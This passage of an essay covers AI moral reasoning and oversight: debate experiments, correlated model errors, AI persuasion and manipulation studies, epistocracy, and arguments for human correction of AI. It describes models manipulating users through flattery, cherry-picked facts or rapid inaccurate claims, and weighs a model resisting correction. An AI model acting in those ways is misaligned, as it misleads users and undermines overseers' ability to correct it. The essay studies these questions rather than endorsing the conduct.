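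Small chances of failure would add up. If each generation of graders had a 95% chance of selecting systems that really were better, and one failure were enough to spoil the result, the chance of getting through ten generations would be 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues tested similar chains of oversight in four games in 2025, and that the success rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

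Someone also has to choose who does the first grading. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program called MedEthEx, which learned from a medical ethicist's judgements about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. According to the paper, the program could only approximate what that ethicist would advise and had no way to learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

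Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict avoids some of this difficulty, and MoReBench showed that it can work. Experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality about 30 dilemmas, and the scores reflected the differences. High-quality arguments for opposite conclusions scored almost the same on average, at 0.53 and 0.55, as they should with a fair grader. But this also means that the grade doesn't push a system towards the right conclusion if good arguments exist on both sides.

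The strongest objection to the ladder is that good reasoning may start from wrong intuitions. A system could become extremely skilled at reasoning from a false moral premise, and each new generation would defend that premise better. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the ideal follower of Kant may be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, in which case the ladder would never provide a way to choose between them.

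The reply is that people evidently know some things that consistency alone can't establish. The belief that the universe appeared five minutes ago, complete with false memories and fossils, is consistent, but hardly anyone thinks it is as reasonable as the belief that the universe is billions of years old. Whatever lets people see this may also let a sufficiently good philosopher see which moral premises are true. Bentham's Bulldog compares this with biology, where a competent student can see that evolution is true. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because biologists who started with the wrong theory could use fossils to correct it.

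### Agreement between separate systems

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people could also build several systems separately and trust them where their answers converge. This can be powerful if the systems make their mistakes independently. Suppose five systems answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7<sup>3</sup> × 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.7<sup>4</sup> × 0.3 + 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

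If five systems are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time, and when all five agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%, even though they are unanimous. Independence also doesn't help if the systems are wrong more often than right. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

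Current models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies had built them.

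Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

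Researchers could measure these shared errors because they knew the correct answers. On a moral question, they would see only that the models agreed. The models might agree because the conclusion is true, because they were trained on much the same text, or because their developers hired similar raters and wrote similar rules.

One reply is to make the systems less alike by training them on different text and giving them different rules of reasoning. In a related suggestion, Shulman told 80,000 Hours that computer scientists on the left and the right could each train a model to predict the world accurately, then compare what the models treat as true. He likens this to geology, where scientists from religions with incompatible creation stories agree about the age of the dinosaurs, even though they didn't start out wanting the same answer. Agreement between opponents is much better evidence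 than agreement between five companies in the same city. But this method is best suited to facts, because training a model to predict events doesn't correct its values when they are wrong.

### Debate before a human judge

People can also check a conclusion through AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument can still understand the flaw once an opponent points it out.

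In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested this on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and gave them claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Each judge first said whether a claim was true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources and taking questions from the judge. In others, a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. There were 448 sessions of each type.

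| Judges | Debate, before → after | Single adviser, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The difference came mostly from judges with mainstream views. Among the sceptics it was less than five points and could be due to chance. When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, only 49% of them still had the right answer at the end. A user who discusses a moral question with one chatbot is in much the same position as the judges who had a single adviser.

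*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with 507 people, who took part in five versions of the experiment covering ten less familiar topics in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). There were only two possible answers, so accuracy after a debate was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When the team combined several people's judgements and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

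Debate was less reliable with AI judges, which the upper steps of a ladder would need. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%. In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but often did no better than the judge answering alone when the debaters had no such advantage.

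The better debater may win even when it is wrong. Both teams reduced this risk by using the same model on both sides, which makes the debaters equally skilled. But a falsehood that flatters the judge, or fits what she already believes, may still take less skill to defend than an unwelcome truth.

Carro and colleagues studied panels of AI judges that discussed a debate among themselves. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Using different models may therefore do more to keep judges accurate than adding copies of the same one.

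Another response is to make the exchange less of a contest. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recommends that the systems work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. The judge then relies less on her impression of who argued better. This should work well when the disagreement does come down to points she can check.

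Neither experiment with human judges tested moral questions. The researchers could report that debate improved accuracy only because they already knew which claims were true. Debate may well help people judge moral arguments too, but nobody can measure the improvement the same way.

### The methods applied to case A

Suppose the model in case A, which calls buying factory-farmed meat a serious wrong, is now far better at moral reasoning than its users. Three of the four claims behind its conclusion are mainly factual, so a good record on checkable questions is a strong reason to trust the model on those three claims. For example, if it has correctly predicted how demand affects production in other industries, people have reason to trust its estimate for chicken farming.

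The fourth claim is that it is seriously wrong to cause severe suffering for a benefit one could easily do without. Suppose two systems have equally good forecasting records. One gives most weight to intuitions about particular cases, including the common intuition that there is nothing wrong with a chicken sandwich. The other gives most weight to general principles, including the principle that trivial pleasures don't justify severe suffering. The systems may reach opposite verdicts, and their records would be no reason to prefer either one, while philosophers on the ladder could give both excellent grades.

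Bentham's Bulldog offers one reason to favour the second system. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. An AI system might not share that bias, so it could take proper account of billions of animals where people think of one chicken. But while the bias might lead people to underestimate the total suffering, it doesn't show how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a person's, the point many defenders of meat-eating dispute.

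Debate could help with the factual claims. One system might argue that demand has little effect on production, and its opponent could present the economic evidence. A livestock farmer and a vegan who still disagreed about the fourth claim could test it by asking the systems for the best counterexample. But a judge who eats meat every day has a motive to find the counterexample convincing, so it would be sensible to compare the verdicts of judges with different habits.

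Suppose five systems all endorse the conclusion, and each is right 70% of the time on questions like this, though nobody knows the real figure for moral questions. A user who began with a 30% chance that the conclusion was true should raise it to about 97% if the systems' errors are independent, but only to 50% if their errors are identical. Most people who wrote the training text presumably ate meat, so the systems probably didn't simply copy the majority's opinion. They could still have copied philosophers who write about animals, or the people who rated their answers.

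The same evidence would have a different effect on case B, the claim that members of one ethnic group deserve less moral concern. A user who gave that claim a 1% chance should raise it to 41% if five systems with independent errors endorsed it, but only to just over 2% if the systems' errors were identical. Today's systems have overlapping errors, so the right figure would be much nearer 2%, and she would have good reason to look for a fault that the systems share.

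## Staying open to argument without being manipulated

A user in case A may ask the model why buying factory-farmed meat is a serious wrong and agree half an hour later. She has to decide whether she has learned something or the model is just very good at changing people's minds. If she refuses to listen to such arguments, she will never discover a mistake in her own moral views, but if she believes every argument she can't answer, anyone with a sufficiently capable model can lead her to believe almost anything.

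### Persuasion and manipulation

Open-mindedness is the willingness to take an argument against one's view seriously, and to become less confident in it if the argument is good. It doesn't require people to accept an argument just because they can't answer it on the spot. Most experiments measure persuasion in a broad sense, as any change that a speaker's words make to someone's beliefs or choices. Persuasion is rational if the words work by giving the listener reasons she can assess.

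Manipulation influences people by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning instead of informing it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes it as a way of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Rational persuasion does that too, so the two must differ in method, but philosophers disagree about how.

On one account, manipulators bypass the listener's reason altogether, and on another they covertly exploit weaknesses in how she makes decisions. Noggle treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that, by his own standards, she should not. For example, he might make a friend feel guilty when he knows that she has done nothing wrong. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Noggle's account the most influential but rejects it.

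Three variants of case A show where the accounts differ. In the first, the model gives sound reasons. It presents the evidence on animal suffering and demand for meat, states its moral premise and mentions the best objection. This is rational persuasion under all three accounts, even if it upsets the user.

In the second variant, everything the model tells her is true, but it has selected the facts to mislead. It describes hens in cages and leaves out the cattle that live much better. The model exploits her assumption that an adviser would mention the other facts. It doesn't bypass her reason, because she reasons well from what she has heard. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. Every argument leaves something out, so this kind of manipulation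 is a matter of degree. A speaker who admits to giving only one side misleads people much less.

In the third variant, the model flatters her by saying that anyone as compassionate as she is must already know that eating meat is wrong. The flattery gives her no reason to believe anything about animals. It bypasses her reasoning and exploits her wish to think well of herself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. This tactic can be hard to tell apart from honest criticism, which also gives people reasons to doubt their judgement. A model can fairly point out that a user who eats meat every day has a motive to dismiss an argument against eating meat, and she can allow for that motive when she assesses the argument herself. It becomes manipulation if the model uses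 the point to persuade her to stop assessing arguments and trust the model.

All three variants have the same conclusion, so if it is true in one, it is true in the others. A user who notices the flattery should disregard it, but noticing it does not show that factory farming is acceptable.

### Manipulation by a system that may intend nothing

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as one that defines manipulation from the influencer's side. Such an account is difficult to apply to a language model, because it is unclear whether a model regards any belief as proper or improper. Carroll and colleagues therefore look at four features that a definition for AI systems might use:

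- Incentive: influencing people in this way earns the system a higher score in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as though it were planning how the influence will serve some objective, whether or not it has a mind.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves people worse off.

None of the four is straightforward. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it, or manipulate them without one, for instance by imitating manipulative characters in the novels it learned from. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in a machine. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks human manipulators need only have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. That description fits a system whose training rewards it for getting approval, no matter how it does so.

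Carroll and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. In their view, influence that a person knows about is ordinary persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if they don't. But very few users understand how a language model works, so under a loose definition of covertness, almost everything it does is covert.

Requiring manipulation to be harmful causes a different problem for contested outputs. If a user gave up meat after talking to a model, a vegan would say she had changed for the better, and a livestock farmer might say the model had harmed her. People would have to settle the dispute over meat (case A) before they could tell whether the model had manipulated her. A definition based on the method of influence avoids this.

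A user can't inspect a model's incentives, but she can ask whether its words would still persuade her if she knew exactly why it had chosen them. Sound reasons usually pass this test, but flattery usually fails it, and cherry-picked facts fail it once she learns what the model left out.

### Experiments on moral advice

If people changed their minds mainly because of the reasons in a model's advice, better reasons should persuade them more. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday dilemmas in three online studies in the UK. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

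In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but the team told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference to how much the advice influenced their answers.

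In the second study, 490 people asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. For some of them, the team had secretly instructed it to give useless answers. It told one participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share of a project, to try daily interpretive dance and get at least three kinds of potted plant. People rated this version 71 points lower than the useful one. All the participants then read sensible-sounding advice that the team attributed to AdviceAI, about a dilemma.

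The poor record didn't noticeably weaken the advice. Selfish advice moved answers further towards the selfish option than altruistic advice did, by 24 points among people who had used the good version and 29 points among people who had used the bad one. The difference between these figures could be due to chance, but given the margin of error, the poor record is unlikely to have reduced persuasion by more than about five points.

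The third study gave 663 people selfish advice from the useful version of AdviceAI and varied the reasons for it. Some people got good reasons, some got a bare recommendation followed by a summary of the dilemma, and others got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The bare recommendation moved answers 7 points in the selfish direction, and good reasons were not significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved answers 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this backlash, so they advise caution about it.

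They conclude that people mostly accepted the recommendation because the AI had made it, unless something in the advice looked obviously wrong. That is plausible, but the third study leaves room for doubt. Judging by the reported averages, good reasons moved answers by roughly 10 points, and a real difference of three points would have been hard to detect. The summary of the dilemma also mentioned the $300 offer, which is the best reason for the selfish option, so participants may have worked out the argument for themselves.

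Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found much the same with a more extreme dilemma. They asked 1,269 people from a US panel whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. All the advice came from ChatGPT, but the team attributed some of it to an unnamed moral adviser. The table gives the share of people who then said that pushing him was right.

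| Supposed source | Argument included? | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

The argument made no significant difference in any of the four comparisons, although people found advice with an argument more plausible. In other research, most people say pushing the stranger is wrong, yet at least 70% of each group that read advice to push him said it was right. But the question was hypothetical, and people answered it immediately after reading the advice. Advice might sway them much less on something they had thought about for years.

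Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave it less moral authority but rated it more plausible than those who thought the same words came from an adviser. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people followed the advice to escape a difficult choice, then looked for a respectable reason. If so, a user's belief that an argument convinced her is only weak evidence that it did.

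### Experiments on political persuasion

People often discuss politics with a model for much longer than it takes to read four sentences. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 people in the UK who each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The team measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement, on a 100-point scale, between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

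The most effective instruction, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average, and some methods borrowed from psychology, such as appealing to the user's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

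As persuasion rose, accuracy tended to fall. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when the team told it to use information, and 78% of the time under other instructions. In an average conversation, a model made 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the conditions the team estimated to be most persuasive, it made 22.1 claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate.

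The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. They think the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of making so many claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. AI also beat professional canvassers, by 5.9 points on political opinions and by almost 15p in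 donations out of a £1 bonus.

The models' advantage came largely from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the team made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models then did no better than debaters who had trained for eight hours with the AI that had beaten them.

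Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations between group averages, so they don't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds. People were evidently poor at spotting errors, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

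Most of the effect had worn off when the team questioned many of the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

The very different formats may explain why these results seem to conflict with those on moral advice, where reasons added little. People there read four sentences of reasons, compared with 37 claims in a quarter of an hour here. In both settings, people responded much less to the quality of what they read than they should have. They noticed absurdities such as sentient laptops but missed most false statistics.

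Many of the models' claims in these experiments were true and relevant, so these results don't show that the models manipulate people in every conversation. But a model that makes claims faster than a person can check them exploits a limit of that person's reasoning, even if nobody planned it.

### One hundred surprising arguments

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. A listener might hear 100 arguments for surprising conclusions, of which 10 are sound. If she accepts 80% of the sound arguments and 30% of the flawed ones, she accepts 8 sound arguments and 27 flawed ones, so 23% of the arguments she accepts are sound. If skilled presentation leads her to accept 60% of the flawed arguments, she accepts 54 of them along with the same 8 sound ones, and the sound share falls to 13%.

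Good presentation also makes her more likely to accept sound arguments, but that rate has less room to rise. If she now accepted 95% of them, the share would still be only 15%. Some flawed arguments have true conclusions, so slightly more of her beliefs may be true than these figures suggest.

She could adopt a stricter rule, accepting an argument only if she had looked hard for a fault and found none. Suppose this reduces her acceptance rates to 40% for sound arguments and 5% for flawed ones. She then accepts 4 sound arguments and, on average, 4.5 flawed ones, so the share of accepted arguments that are sound rises to 47%. But she now rejects six of the ten sound arguments, up from two. A stricter rule helps only if it stops a larger proportion of flawed arguments than of sound ones, and in practice it will nearly always stop some of both. Most of the arguments she accepts will be sound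 only if her acceptance rate for sound arguments is more than nine times her rate for flawed ones.

How strict she should be depends on which mistake is worse. If she wrongly accepts case A, she gives up some meals. If she wrongly accepts case B, the claim that one ethnic group deserves less moral concern, she may treat people unjustly for years, so it makes sense to demand much more of an argument for case B. A livestock farmer could reply that accepting case A would threaten his livelihood, so even the choice of how strict to be involves a value judgement.

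### Learning not to listen

The American psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended a very strict rule in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay he later reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex. A friend had complained that too few people have the basic skill of believing a valid argument. Alexander at first agreed, but then decided teaching this skill would be a terrible idea, because he could out-argue most uneducated people whether or not he was right.

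He had once been in their position. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field where false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, he should ignore how convincing an argument sounds and believe the experts.

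The calculation supports him. If the listener accepted 80% of both sound and flawed arguments, 10% of those she accepted would be sound, the same proportion as among all 100. Being convinced would then give her no evidence that an argument was sound. Someone talking to a model that argues far better than she does may be close to this position.

If she follows the rule, she misses out on all ten sound arguments unless experts accept them first. That is a small loss in ancient history, where specialists can check claims against inscriptions and pottery, but it may be a large one in ethics. A slaveholder who couldn't answer the abolitionists might have decided that clever people can argue for anything and gone on as before, with the support of most of the authorities he respected. People are also likely to apply the rule mainly to conclusions they dislike.

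### The dogmatism paradox

An even stricter listener might decide in advance to ignore all arguments against something she knows. The American philosopher Saul Kripke showed that there is a surprisingly good argument for doing this, now called the dogmatism paradox. Applied to case B, it runs as follows:

1. She knows that the claim in case B is false.
2. If the claim is false, any evidence for it is misleading.
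3. So she knows that any evidence for it will be misleading.
4. People should ignore evidence that they know to be misleading.
5. So she should decide now to ignore all future evidence for the claim.

The same reasoning would let people close their minds about anything they know, though most readers will be tempted to agree with it in this case. People who only think they know something would use it too, like the slaveholder who was sure he knew slavery was permissible.

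Gilbert Harman, who published the paradox in 1973, replied that new evidence can take knowledge away. Someone may know from the sign on the door that a shop closes at six. If an assistant then tells her that the hours have changed, she no longer knows that it closes at six, even if the assistant is mistaken. She therefore can't use her earlier knowledge as a reason to dismiss what the assistant says.

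The reader of case B doesn't need a policy of ignoring evidence, because her confidence already protects her. If she is 99% sure that the claim is false, an argument that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false should reduce her confidence only to 98%. Enough independent arguments of that strength should still change her mind, but many arguments from one model should move her far less.

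Listening to an argument that some group of people matters less takes time, even when it barely changes the listener's mind, and members of that group have to hear yet again that they matter less. People can reasonably decline to listen for either reason without claiming that no argument could ever support that view.

### Waiting, asking around and hiding the author

A less drastic defence is to change one's belief at once but delay acting on it. The user in case A might raise her estimate of the chance that the claim is true from 30% to 50%, then wait a few weeks before making any large decision. Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades, so waiting lets her find out how much of the change in her belief lasts.

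But she may forget good reasons as quickly as bad ones, so the reasons she remembers aren't necessarily the sound ones. She should write the argument down and read it again. If the claim is true, waiting also means buying more of the meat. Delay is therefore most useful before steps that are hard to reverse, such as giving away her savings or cutting off her family, and less useful before low-risk ones, such as eating lentils for a month.

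She can also look for the best reply from an independent source. This is the principle behind debate, and it works well against one-sided selections of facts, because an opponent has a strong incentive to mention what the first speaker left out. Suppose the listener who accepted 8 sound arguments and 54 flawed ones reads the best reply to each, then abandons a quarter of the sound ones and 70% of the flawed ones. She keeps 6 sound arguments and about 16 flawed ones, so the sound share rises from 13% to 27%.

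She lost time and two sound arguments, which she gave up because the replies seemed better than they were. Independent replies are also hard to get. A second model may make the same mistakes as the first, and the meat industry is independent of the model but has a stake in the outcome. Someone who has studied the subject and doesn't mind which side wins would be better, if she can find such a person.

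The last defence is to judge the argument without knowing who wrote it. If people follow advice because of its source, hiding the source should make them look at the reasons. The experiments suggest that the benefit may be modest, because changing the label from AI to human made little difference to how much people changed their minds. Having someone else first restate the argument in a few plain sentences helps more. This removes the flattery and most of the unnecessary claims, and the models were much less persuasive when they had to be brief. But a careless summary may also remove a qualification that the argument needs.

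Hiding the author also removes useful evidence. The user should want to know whether the source of the factual claims behind case A has been accurate before, especially as she is unlikely to notice false claims on her own. But she can compare the moral premise with her judgements about other cases without knowing whether a philosopher, a farmer or a machine wrote it. So she might first consider that premise with the author's name hidden, then reveal the name before deciding how far to trust the factual claims.

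## Whether humans should have the final word

Suppose a city council asks a model whether the city's school canteens should keep buying factory-farmed chicken. As in case A, the model answers that buying the meat is a serious wrong. The councillors read its reasons, find no fault in them, and vote to keep buying the chicken. They may have made a moral mistake, but many people would say they still had the right to decide.

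The model and the council may each have authority, but of different kinds. A source has epistemic authority over someone if it is more likely than they are to be right on a question. Decision authority is the right to settle what will be done, whoever is more likely to be right. A surgeon usually knows better than her patient whether an operation is wise, but the patient may still refuse it. If a model one day reasons about ethics better than any councillor, it will have epistemic authority over the council, but that alone won't settle whether it should also decide what the children eat.

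### Knowing best and being in charge

Political philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy". *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out an influential argument for it, which is that some political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and that elite should therefore rule. The argument would also apply to an elite that was not human.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), the American philosopher David Estlund rejects the last step. He grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but he calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that they therefore have authority over everyone else: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis, and Estlund looks for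 a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept.

A point of view can be qualified even if it is mistaken. Estlund argues that even if the Pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he applies the same reasoning against giving educated people or economists more political power, because some reasonable citizens could doubt that they know best. A livestock farmer could reasonably have such doubts about a model. But Estlund disqualifies the belief that one's own race has a right to rule others, so someone who believes case B, the claim that one ethnic group deserves less moral concern, could not block a law on equal treatment by rejecting equality. Somebody has to decide which views qualify, and critics doubt that there is a principled way to do it.

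None of this entitles people to decide however they like. Estlund compares democracy with trial by jury. A jailer shouldn't free a convicted prisoner just because he thinks, even correctly, that the jury made a mistake. The verdict binds him because juries tend to reach the right answer and people can see that they do. A coin toss would be just as fair, but people would have little reason to respect the result. By the same reasoning, a council that refused to look at any evidence about hens would weaken its claim to obedience.

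Estlund also concedes, in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would, and that some bosses are legitimate. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that a nutritionist may not force a healthy diet on anyone but, according to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. If so, the council's ignorance might disqualify it from deciding without giving the model the right to decide.

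### When following a machine would be legitimate

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, defends a view more favourable to machines. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement, and if getting the question right matters more than deciding it for oneself. The second condition is rarely met when someone is choosing a husband.

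Suppose a city's engineers choose the right dose of chlorine for the water on 80 days out of 100, and a model does so on 95. The engineers already have a duty to keep the water safe, and following the model would cut their mistakes from 20 to five. Raz's test then supports following the model. If a model were equally reliable about ethics, the test could also support following it on school lunches.

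In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) modifies this account and finds that the modified version rarely supports rule by moral experts. People benefit from following an expert only if they can reliably tell who the expert is. Suppose the engineers must choose between two models, one right 95% of the time and the other 50%. If they pick the better one with probability *p*, they will be right with probability 0.95*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). This exceeds their own 80% accuracy only if *p* is above two-thirds.

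On questions about water, people can look up each model's results. Viehoff points out that a person who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, but she can only judge someone else's moral record by her own moral views. A vegan and a farmer will therefore tend to choose different experts. Political authority has to bind most of the community, and it can't do so if each faction has good reason to follow a different model.

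People could agree to obey one model without judging its expertise, as a child obeys her parents because they are her parents. That would produce agreement, but Viehoff thinks the policy is very unlikely to be worth adopting. People would have no way to notice if the model stopped being reliable. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* makes a different objection, that Raz's test doesn't correctly identify when a democracy's authority is legitimate. The test is still useful for narrow technical tasks, where people can agree on what counts as success.

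### The argument for human finality

Showing that a machine has no right to rule doesn't yet show that people should always have the last word. The argument for that has four premises:

1. People have to live under the decision, so they should control it.
2. Someone must be answerable for the decision, and a machine can't be.
3. Nobody can yet verify that a system's values are good enough to trust.
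4. Mistakes must stay correctable, so somebody must be able to overrule the system.
5. Therefore people should have the final word on what is done.

The premise that humans live under the decision will stay true even as technology improves, because humans will still be the ones eating the lunches. But it supports giving a say to everyone affected, and in case A the chickens are affected most. It also doesn't show which people should prevail when those affected disagree.

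The need for a person to answer for decisions may also be permanent. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that when a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, a person should make the decision and feel its weight. She thinks this is part of respecting the person affected, and that a machine couldn't offer that respect even if its decisions were always correct. She proposes a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. Having a person sign off on a machine's decision might not be enough, because people who supervise a machine are under pressure to agree with it and may end up just taking the blame for its errors.

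Her argument is persuasive about how people should be treated, but following it could mean imprisoning more people wrongly. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges wrongly imprison five defendants in every 1,000 and a machine would wrongly imprison one. Keeping human judges would then mean four more wrongful imprisonments per 1,000 defendants. Some defendants would sensibly choose the machine. A person could still be answerable for setting it up and reviewing its verdicts, though Susienka would regard that as a weaker kind of responsibility.

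The premise that AI systems' values are unverified would no longer hold if researchers learned to verify them. Mistakes will need correcting for as long as anyone can make them, but that requires only that someone independent can reverse a decision. For now that has to be a person, because nobody has verified other AI systems either. With good verification, a second AI system might be able to fill that role. The permanent part of the case for giving humans the final word therefore rests mainly on people's right to run their own lives and answer to each other, and much less on their being good at ethics.

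### Anthropic's reasons for human correction

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a document of January 2026 that the company uses in training its models, relies mostly on the premises that could lapse. Anthropic wants Claude to give priority to being "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, even above being ethical. Its reason is that training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without anyone knowing, perhaps including the model. It considers four possibilities:

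| | Model accepts correction | Model resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | Little is lost | Things may go well, by luck |
| Bad values | People can prevent disaster | Possible catastrophe |

The argument depends on whether anyone can verify the model's values, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that accepting correction causes a loss of one unit if the model's values are good and none if they are bad, while resisting it causes a loss of 100 units if they are bad and none if they are good. With a 10% chance of bad values, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units for accepting correction and 0.1 × 100 = 10 units for resisting it. Resisting has the lower expected loss only if the chance of bad values is below about 1%, and no one can currently establish that it is.

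A model could make this calculation and wrongly conclude that its own values were good. Anthropic therefore wants the commitment to hold even if Claude rejects the reasoning behind it. The company admits that it may restrict a trustworthy model in ways it would regret if it could verify the model's values, and it promises to give the model more autonomy as trust grows.

An AI can accept correction without obeying every order. Claude may express strong disagreement through legitimate channels and, like a conscientious objector, decline to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent. It must not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape, including to prevent an appropriate person from stopping it. If the council had such a model ordering its food, the model could report that it considered the chicken order wrong, or decline to place the order if it found it abhorrent, but it couldn't secretly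 order lentils instead.

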